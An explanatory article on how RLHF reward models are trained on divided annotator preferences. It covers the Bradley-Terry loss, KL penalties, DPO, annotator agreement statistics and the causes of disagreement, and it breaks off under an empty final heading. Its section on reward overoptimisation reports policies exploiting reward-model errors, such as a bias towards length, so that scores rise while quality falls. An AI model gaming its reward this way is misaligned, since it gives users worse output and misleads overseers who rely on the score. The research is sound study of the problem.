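# Reward models trained on disagreeing human preferences, and their effect on generated text

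## How a reward model is trained and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' output. Annotators, usually paid contractors, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to predict human preference. They then adjust the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce responses with high scores.

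Annotators often disagree. Some disagreements come from mistakes, as when one annotator overlooks a factual error and picks the worse response. In other cases, both annotators have read carefully but want different things, so no single answer suits everybody. The standard method records both kinds of disagreement in the same way.

### Origins

RLHF took its modern form in research on simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on contractors' comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. The method was meant for tasks in which a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a formula for it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip.

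*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to almost any kind of instruction. Annotators preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a conversational assistant from Anthropic, and also updated the reward model and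 the policy about once a week with new comparisons. By 2024, the procedure was settled enough for *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) to review it as a pipeline with three typical phases: supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning.

### From a prompt to a preference pair

One of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues print can serve as the prompt. In it, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips because he is nervous about his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, and they will cycle to the beach, where it will be too cool to swim.

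Training starts from a language model that has learned to predict the next word from a large body of text. Such a model can continue the post, but its training does not favour a good summary over another paragraph of the same story. Supervised fine-tuning partly corrects this. Developers collect examples of the behaviour they want and train the model to imitate them; in this case, the examples were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as copying behaviour that people like without working out what they like about it. Stiennon and colleagues also point out that the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

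The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. Take two machine-written summaries of the beach post:

- Summary A has him going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do.
- Summary B mentions that this is his first ever date and that they will cycle. It asks for tips, adds that he is nervous and excited, and ends with his thanks.

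The annotators' instructions listed six qualities, including accuracy, brevity and similarity to the post's style. Qualities higher on the list carried more weight, but there were no firm rules for trading one off against another. An annotator who values coverage and tone could therefore reasonably choose B, while one who wants the shortest usable version could reasonably choose A, and this would be a divided preference. If one summary had falsely claimed that the couple planned to swim, an annotator who chose it for its accuracy would have made a mistake.

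### Scores, probabilities and the loss

To build the reward model, developers usually copy the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with one that produces a single number. They then need a rule that connects two scores with a choice between two responses. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two authors who published it in 1952. It takes the chance of preferring one response to be the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

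P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores for the two responses to the same prompt. If the reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.2, the reward gap is 1.0, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and according to Bai and colleagues, one point of reward gap corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

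Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator made:

loss = −log P(preferred response beats the other)

The loss in the example is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the annotator chose B, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if the annotator chose A. Each training step changes the reward model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of pairs, so a label for B widens the gap in B's favour and a label for A narrows it.

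The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score has no meaning as an absolute grade. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would yield the same 73%. This is why both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that human-written responses averaged zero.

The predicted percentages can be quite accurate. Bai and colleagues checked them on pairs held out from training and found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. When it predicted a 73% chance that annotators would prefer a response, they chose it about 73% of the time. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. But calibration is measured across the whole pool of annotators and pairs. A prediction of 73% could mean that one group always prefers B and a smaller group always prefers A, or that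 all annotators share the same preference and sometimes make mistakes.

### Where disagreement drops out of the data

Suppose three annotators could judge the beach summaries, and two would choose B and one would choose A. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues would usually have collected a label from only one of them, so that they could cover more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for most comparisons in the InstructGPT project because of cost. In Bai and colleagues' set-up, the crowdworker holding the conversation chose between the two replies and carried on from there. The dataset then contains only "A" or "B", depending on which annotator judged the pair.

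A team that gathers several labels for each pair can merge them by majority vote. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the pairs that enough annotators had judged. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. This is an improvement if the researchers' choices are the standard and the outvoted annotators were wrong. But if the third annotator simply likes short summaries, the vote discards that preference just as it would discard an accidental label.

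The strength of a preference is usually lost too. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept some of it by letting contractors call two clips equally good and counting each tie in the loss as half a vote for each clip. They also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, because people make some errors however obvious the choice is. With this assumption, a reward gap of 1.0 gives a 71% chance that the contractor picks the higher-reward clip, compared with 73% under the plain formula. That chance never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

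Later language-model projects collected more detailed judgements than they used in training. Annotators for the Reddit summaries marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only which summary they preferred. Bai and colleagues also recorded preference strength. They left out comparisons with the weakest available preference, where annotators might be most likely to disagree, and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, however strong the preference. Annotators can also rate responses instead of comparing them. Under the guidelines of *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset for training reward models, they grade a response from 0 to 4 on scales such as helpfulness and correctness. A grade at least records how good the response seemed, which a choice between two responses does not.

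Finally, the loss does not include the annotator's identity. Ouyang and colleagues compute it from triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Their annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, so one person's taste could produce between six and 36 pairs, which will rarely contradict each other. The loss averages over the pairs from each prompt, so long rankings do not count for more than short ones. Ouyang and colleagues hired only about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues held.

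Ouyang and colleagues tested how much a reward model depends on which annotators labelled its training data. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 69.6% accuracy for the unseen group, against 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data. The drop is small, which suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular individuals. However, all five groups came from one team that the company had screened and instructed, so the test did not include people with a different background. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to a specific group of people, and doubted that the average annotator's preference is always the right target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority.

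### Training the policy against the score

The reward model is then held fixed while the policy is trained. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes responses that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely. All three language-model projects started from supervised or similarly prepared models, and the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. No human reads these responses during training. For the beach post, the policy receives 1.2 for summary B and 0.2 for summary A, regardless of how the annotators split.

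The score is rarely the whole objective. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues give, the policy π earns, for each response y to a prompt x,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the reference model, normally the supervised model from which training began. The second term is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who defined the underlying measure of distance between probability distributions). It is zero for a response that both models produce with the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour that response more than the reference model does. Stiennon and colleagues wanted two things from it: to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs close to the sort of text on which the reward model had been trained.

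The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the reference model π₀. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A and B. With β = 1, the one-point gap makes the best policy write B about 2.7 times as often as A, which is the same 73 to 27 split that the reward model predicted for annotators. With β = 0.05, the value in the main summarisation runs, the ratio becomes e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to one. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, so the second ratio indicates only the direction in which training pushes the policy. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β in the hope of preserving skills that the policy was losing, the reward fell considerably and some of those skills still did not fully return.

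### When scores rise and quality falls

Reward overoptimisation occurs when, during training, a policy's scores keep rising while the quality they should predict declines. It can happen because a reward model is estimated from limited data and rates some responses too highly, and training the policy to maximise its score makes those responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Annotators then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, annotators preferred them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the actual and predicted preferences moved in opposite directions.

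Their final reward model had at least one such weakness, which was that it rewarded policies too much for length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect without collecting new human judgements. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher, so part of the later gain was specific to that model. The test is lenient because the same pool of crowdworkers produced the comparisons in both halves, and it would not reveal any fault the two models shared. Overoptimisation can also occur without disagreement among annotators, since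 a reward model trained on a small dataset of unanimous labels would still have errors for a policy to exploit.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Chaudhari and colleagues call it a reformulation of the objective. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the score of a response as β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity is the same for A and B, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves a reward gap written in terms of only the policy and the reference model, which developers can put into the Bradley-Terry loss to train the policy on the preference pairs.

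For the beach post, a label for B makes summary B more likely and summary A less likely relative to the reference model, without an intermediate score. DPO trains on the same triples as before, so it also lacks any information that was lost when the labels were put into the dataset. Some related methods make different assumptions. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, mentions one that needs only a verdict of desirable or undesirable on each output, rather than pairs.

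### Rewards from other sources

Reward can also come from sources other than human comparisons. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, and a second language model can judge responses, with or without a written rubric that lists what a good response must contain. *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early project that used both human and AI feedback. Its initial helpful models were trained with RLHF on human helpfulness labels alone, and AI feedback was used to train for harmlessness. For comparison, the project also trained preference models and policies on human labels for both qualities.

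The papers that established RLHF all date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show how much of a current model's training still relies on human preference pairs. They do give a reason to expect such pairs to keep some role. Bai and colleagues thought human feedback was most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise or automate. The choice between the two beach summaries fits that description, because it has no answer key and anyone writing a rubric would first have to decide how much brevity is worth. An AI judge could make the choice cheaply, but its verdict would enter the same loss as a human label, and the annotator who preferred the shorter summary would be no better represented.

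## How often annotators disagree and why

Annotators who compare the same two responses to an open-ended request usually choose the same one between 60% and 80% of the time, while choosing at random would give 50%. This agreement rate doesn't measure how often they are right. Measuring that requires a standard outside the annotators, such as an expert's verdict or a known answer. Two annotators can agree and both be wrong because they missed an invented fact in a summary, or they can disagree about which of two poems is funnier without either making a mistake.

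### Allowing for chance

Whether an agreement rate is high depends on how often people would agree by chance. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that researchers and hired annotators agreed on 38% of items in a Reddit summarisation task and 44% in a sentiment task. The annotators were picking the best of four texts, so guessing would have produced agreement 25% of the time, which is lower than both reported rates.

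Cohen's kappa puts such figures on a common scale:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. With four equally popular options, 38% agreement gives a kappa of (0.38 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.17. With two equally popular options, 72% agreement gives (0.72 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.44.

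Chance agreement also depends on how often annotators use each answer. If two people each mark 90% of responses as harmless at random, they will agree about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement rate of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17.

When annotators grade the strength of a preference, a weighted kappa can penalise some disagreements more than others. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between two answers. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", neighbouring answers receive a penalty of 1 and opposite ends a penalty of 16. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance, so readers cannot convert it into a simple agreement rate.

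### Published agreement figures

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on Reddit summaries in several ways. Bai and colleagues gave a single agreement figure for the conversations behind HH-RLHF, Anthropic's open dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues analysed two datasets for which only merged labels had been public, and released the individual judgements.

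MultiPref has 10,000 preference pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, marking one response as slightly or significantly better, or the two as tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators graded each response. Zhang and colleagues turned these grades into preferences, treating a difference of one point as slight and anything larger as significant. They used about 12,000 pairs, including disputed ones that the public release had left out. In both datasets, they counted preferences as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

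| Data | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Two annotators choose the same summary | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers choose the same summary | About 65% on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers choose the same summary after discussing it | About 95% |
| HH-RLHF | A crowdworker and a researcher choose the same reply | About 63% |
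| MultiPref | Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% |
| MultiPref | Pairs on which each response has an annotator who significantly prefers it | 11% |
| MultiPref | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Pairs with diverging preferences | 24% |
| HelpSteer2 | Pairs on which each response has an annotator who significantly prefers it | 15% |
| HelpSteer2 | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.389 |

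These figures don't rank the datasets by disagreement. HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs than MultiPref, but more pairs with strong preferences on both sides. Adding annotators also raises the chance that at least one will dissent. If every annotator had an independent 17% chance of choosing the less popular response, two annotators would disagree on 28% of pairs, but a group of four would be split on 52%.

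Agreement also varies with the difficulty of the pairs. The 65% figure for researchers comes from comparing two samples from the same RLHF-trained policy, while the 80% figure comes from comparing a human-written summary with one from a model that had only supervised training. A team could therefore raise its agreement rate by choosing easier pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns against this, because comparisons selected for high agreement may teach a model only superficial distinctions. It also cites evidence that the annotation interface affects how often people agree.

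Recruitment and training also affect agreement. Stiennon and colleagues had new annotators practise on shared examples, explained the researchers' choices on some of them, and kept only annotators who agreed with the researchers often enough. They later dismissed the weakest performers. The 72% agreement rate therefore comes from a selected and trained team, and a random group of readers might well agree less.

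### What 72% agreement implies about errors

Suppose that every pair has one correct answer and that each annotator misses it with the same probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.72

This gives e ≈ 0.17, or about one wrong label in six. (The equation has a second solution, 0.83, which would mean that annotators are usually wrong.) The majority label from three annotators is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 8%. On these assumptions, collecting two more labels per pair would more than halve the label noise.

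By the same calculation, if a researcher also errs 17% of the time, the majority choice of three annotators should match the researcher's on 78% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%.

However, the same numbers can arise without any errors. Suppose that 83% of people prefer one response in each pair and 17% sincerely prefer the other. Two people picked at random will agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three will match a fourth person's choice 78% of the time. In the same equation, e is now the size of a minority whose preferences a majority vote would discard.

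Even where correct answers exist, the estimate depends on errors being spread evenly across pairs. If annotators instead never erred on 40% of pairs and erred 37% of the time on the rest, two annotators would still agree on 72% of pairs, but the average error rate would be 22%. A majority of three would be wrong on 19% of pairs rather than 8%, because voting helps little when each annotator's error rate is close to 50%. The majority would match a researcher's choice only 73% of the time. The observed 77% suggests that errors on the Reddit summaries, if they were errors, were less concentrated than this.

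Shared mistakes increase agreement. If most annotators prefer the longer response even when it is less accurate, they will agree more often but also be wrong more often. Adding annotators with the same habit will not reveal the problem.

### Estimates of label noise

Published estimates of label noise differ mainly because they use different standards of correctness. Stiennon and colleagues used the researchers' own choices as the standard and estimated that annotators matched them on 73% of comparisons in the training data, which makes 27% of the labels noise. The same calculation for HH-RLHF gives 37%. But the researchers' choices were not a reliable standard either. On the summaries with the most researcher labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 percentage points), while researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time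 (±4 points).

Looking for visible mistakes in the responses gives a much lower figure. Zhang and colleagues attributed 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, at least partly to errors in a response, which works out to between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. This figure omits errors that every annotator missed. It also includes cases where annotators noticed the same error but disagreed about how much it mattered, and those labels may not be wrong.

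### Four meanings of a disagreement

When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, one of them may have made a mistake. For example, HelpSteer2 includes a request for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could easily prefer that response, but a mathematician could resolve the disagreement.

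Annotators may also disagree because the task is unclear. In another HelpSteer2 prompt, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displays the program's command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and only the user knows which they meant.

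Annotators' instructions can leave similar gaps. Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post by a woman planning her wedding, who fears she will cry while shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14. She also describes problems with her bridal party. One summary covers both subjects but wrongly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fears of crying and of offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. As with the beach summaries, the instructions left the trade-off to the annotators.

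Even when the task is clear, annotators may disagree because they want different things. MultiPref includes a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, with one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Which answer is better depends on how much the reader wants to read. Other pairs divide people by their values, as when a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and one response rejects physical discipline while the other lists methods. More detailed instructions could produce agreement here only by telling annotators which side to take.

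Finally, an annotator may have no settled preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. One participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. If the task had been to choose between that reply and another, this person would still have produced a label.

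These causes can overlap, and other classifications divide them differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and to interactions between them, as when different groups of people interpret an ambiguous text differently. It puts both errors and preferences under the annotator, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. This separation doesn't identify errors, because errors can also be systematic. For example, annotators may habitually overlook mistakes in long responses, and a model could learn that habit.

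### How common each cause is

Zhang and colleagues tried to count how often each cause of disagreement occurs. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with every cause that seemed to apply. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 for choosing exactly the same set of causes.

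| Cause of the divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal or caution on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
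| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or degenerate output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because many pairs have more than one cause. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer responses on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. The datasets differ partly because their prompts and responses do. For example, disputes over two kinds of refusal made up a fifth of the MultiPref sample but did not occur in the HelpSteer2 sample.

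From this analysis, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from individual leanings rather than annotator error. They reported that factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements. The error row is consistent with this, since error played no part in 86% of the MultiPref sample and 76% of the HelpSteer2 sample. If these percentages are based on the 50 new pairs, however, they are quite uncertain. The 14% of MultiPref disagreements that did involve error would have a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 26%.

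The larger uncertainty is whether the categories identify annotators' actual reasons. When a long response is paired with a short one, an annotator who preferred the long one for its detail would leave the same label as one who missed a mistake in it, so researchers can reasonably list length as a cause without knowing which happened. The 75% also combines differences in taste with disagreements over unclear prompts, which a clarifying question might resolve. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that most splits are careless mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that each opposing label records a stable personal preference.

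Zhang and colleagues were concerned that standard reward models give these divided pairs reward gaps similar to those for pairs where annotators agree.

### Whether annotators had a preference to report

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether each annotator had a preference in the first place, which is assumed both by those who treat disagreement as error and by those who treat it as diversity. MultiPref can't test this because each of the four annotators judges a pair only once, so a split doesn't show whether any of them would make the same choice again. If all four leaned slightly towards the same response and would each choose it 60% of the time, they would not be unanimous on 84% of pairs, even though their preferences were identical.

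The argument draws on decades of research on surveys and decision-making. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Later researchers suggested that some respondents have no opinion but answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that others construct an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than about the equivalent 10% mortality rate.

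Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be defensible to train on. They are concerned about answers that reflect no preference at all, and answers that change systematically with irrelevant features such as wording. They argue that such answers are most likely when people judge abstract or value-laden matters such as harm and political neutrality.

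#### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency by finding cases in which the same annotator had given similar items scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 such cases among 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%), a dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts are. The PRISM figure may overstate the inconsistency because it includes pairs with matching prompts but different chatbot responses, which can deserve different scores. When they required the responses to match too, 66 of the 136 cases remained, and 44 remained when they also required the same model.

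Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these 44 cases showed no underlying preference, 14 showed a preference constructed on the spot, and four showed a misunderstanding or lapse of attention. The remaining case seemed to show a real but unsettled view. Every case involving greetings or similar small talk went into the first group, but this may partly reflect the sorting method, because the type of content was one of the criteria.

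PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether a change of wording altered the rating. They used seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which they considered equivalent in meaning. On those three, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave zero to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large differences were rarer, at 5%, for two innocuous questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

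#### The 18.6% figure

The most striking result concerns what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random selection of the same annotator's ratings

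Annotators with a ratio below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between the ratio and the mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five annotators, which classified each prompt as harmful or not by majority vote with a threshold of 50. They report that removing the high-inconsistency annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

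The ratio, however, measures how much an annotator's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether the annotator contradicts themselves. An annotator who carefully separates mild from severe prompts about self-harm would have a higher ratio than one who gives them all 95. Ratings near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could account for part of the correlation. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, meaning their ratings varied less within a theme than across random selections.

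The size of the effect is also uncertain. An appendix lists 17 prompts whose label flipped when only the lower-inconsistency half of the annotators voted and 11 when only the higher-inconsistency half did, but it doesn't derive the 18.6% from these counts. It also doesn't give the number of flips to expect between two random panels of five from the same pool, which would not be zero for prompts with ratings close to 50. The result shows that the choice of annotators can change harm labels in small panels, but not that the filtered labels are more accurate.

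The study has several limits, many of which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They could not observe what annotators were thinking, and another researcher might have classified borderline cases differently. Because they examined only inconsistent PRISM cases in detail, they could not estimate how common absent preferences are overall. A single researcher decided which PluriHarms prompts were equivalent. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by their measures would improve a reward model. Both datasets consist of numerical ratings, and a person whose scores drift by 20 points might still choose the same response each time when comparing two side by side.

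### When several responses are acceptable

A forced choice can also make people seem to disagree when they would accept either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Malaysia with prompts based on local online discussions of subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models each wrote one response to every prompt. Three participants judged each response separately as acceptable or not, and gave a short written reason. The final data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts.

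On 85 of the prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements. Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner discards responses with majority support, and that a forced choice can make annotators appear to prefer one answer.

The 79% is less surprising given that participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each judgement had been an independent random draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 79% could therefore reflect either several well-founded points of view or general leniency. Chua and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many responses participants accepted and how unpopular those responses were. This doesn't settle the question, because the correlation would also be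 near zero if people accepted responses at random.

The written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation rather than a personal insult. If forced to choose, a participant who accepted both might pick either, and the label would wrongly suggest that the other was unacceptable.

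The study is small, and Chua and colleagues present it as a diagnostic exercise, not an estimate for Malaysia as a whole. They chose prompts on which background might affect people's judgements, so the results are weak evidence about routine requests. They assigned participants to prompts at random, so some people judged regional or ethnic issues outside their own experience. The three responses were meant to agree, disagree and take a balanced view, but on sensitive subjects they sometimes converged on cautious answers, which would make it easier to accept several of them. The study did not include a reward model, which would score all three responses rather than keep only the winner.

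### Telling the causes apart

Asking an annotator the same question again is the most direct test of whether a preference is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. In their example, 500 repeats in a project of 10,000 annotations add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

If two annotators disagree and each keeps giving the same answer, random slips are an unlikely explanation. But their consistency doesn't show whether they differ in taste or have a lasting misunderstanding. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will both appear consistent, as will someone who makes the same factual mistake each time.

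Annotators can also change their answers to repeated items either because their attention lapsed or because they have no preference, and the two can look the same. With two options, a person who chooses at random will repeat their choice about half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, but even 15 matching answers out of 20 would leave a 95% interval of about 53% to 89% for the annotator's true rate of repeating answers. That may be enough to flag an annotator for review, but it's a poor basis for concluding that they have no preferences.

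Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on its phrasing, and swapping two responses tests whether it depends on their order. It is hard to change the wording without changing the meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues give "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as an invalid pair, because the second adds a criterion. Whether their own reactor prompts are equivalent is more debatable, since one is about rapidly increasing reactivity and the other about maximising power output. When two phrasings with the same meaning produce different answers, the judgement is unstable, but the test can't show which answer, if either, reflects what the person wants.

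Annotators' recorded reasons can identify some errors, which consistency checks cannot do. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised to find that annotators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written reference summary. They examined 20 cases with an especially large difference in ratings, read the annotators' explanations, and found that the annotators had been right. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article.

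Reasons can also show that two people interpreted the task differently, which may be why discussion raised researchers' agreement on the Reddit summaries to about 95%. However, some of that increase could have come from one researcher deferring to another. A written reason also doesn't prove that someone already had a preference, since people can form an opinion and a justification for it on the spot.

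Most existing data don't allow even the simplest of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person judge the same output twice. Nobody can calculate how many disagreements in those datasets come from people who would have changed their own answer if asked again.

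## What a single score learns from conflicting labels

A reward model trained on conflicting labels learns a compromise between them. For a single pair of responses, the gap between their rewards reproduces the share of annotators who chose each one. For a larger set, the compromise follows a voting rule called the Borda count. The highest-scoring response may therefore be neither the one that most people prefer nor the one that benefits people most on average.

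### One pair with many labels

Suppose many annotators judge the two beach summaries and a share p of them choose B. Let g be the reward gap r(B) − r(A), and let σ be the logistic function, so that the reward model predicts a share of σ(g). The average loss over all the labels is

L(g) = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

and its slope with respect to the gap is

dL/dg = σ(g) − p

The slope is negative while the prediction is below p and positive once it is above p, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal. Solving σ(g) = p gives

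g = log [p / (1 − p)]

which is the log-odds of the vote. If 80% of annotators choose B and 20% choose A, the best gap is log 4, or 1.39. A vote of 60 to 40 gives 0.41, and an even split gives zero.

Under the same formula, each label for B widens the gap during training in proportion to 1 − σ(g), and each label for A narrows it in proportion to σ(g). At a gap of zero, the two effects are equal. At 1.39, a label for A has four times the effect of a label for B (0.8 against 0.2), which offsets the four-to-one majority of labels for B. If the gap grew to 3, a label for A would have about 20 times the effect. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers a family of models widely used to generate images, also describes preference training as moving the predicted win probabilities until they match the human win rates.

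When labels are unanimous (p = 1), there is no best gap. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the length of training or a penalty on large scores limits the gap. Majority voting has the same effect on divided labels. Replacing an 80–20 vote with one label for B removes the contrary labels that limited the gap, so the target changes from 1.39 to an unlimited gap.

### What a small gap can mean

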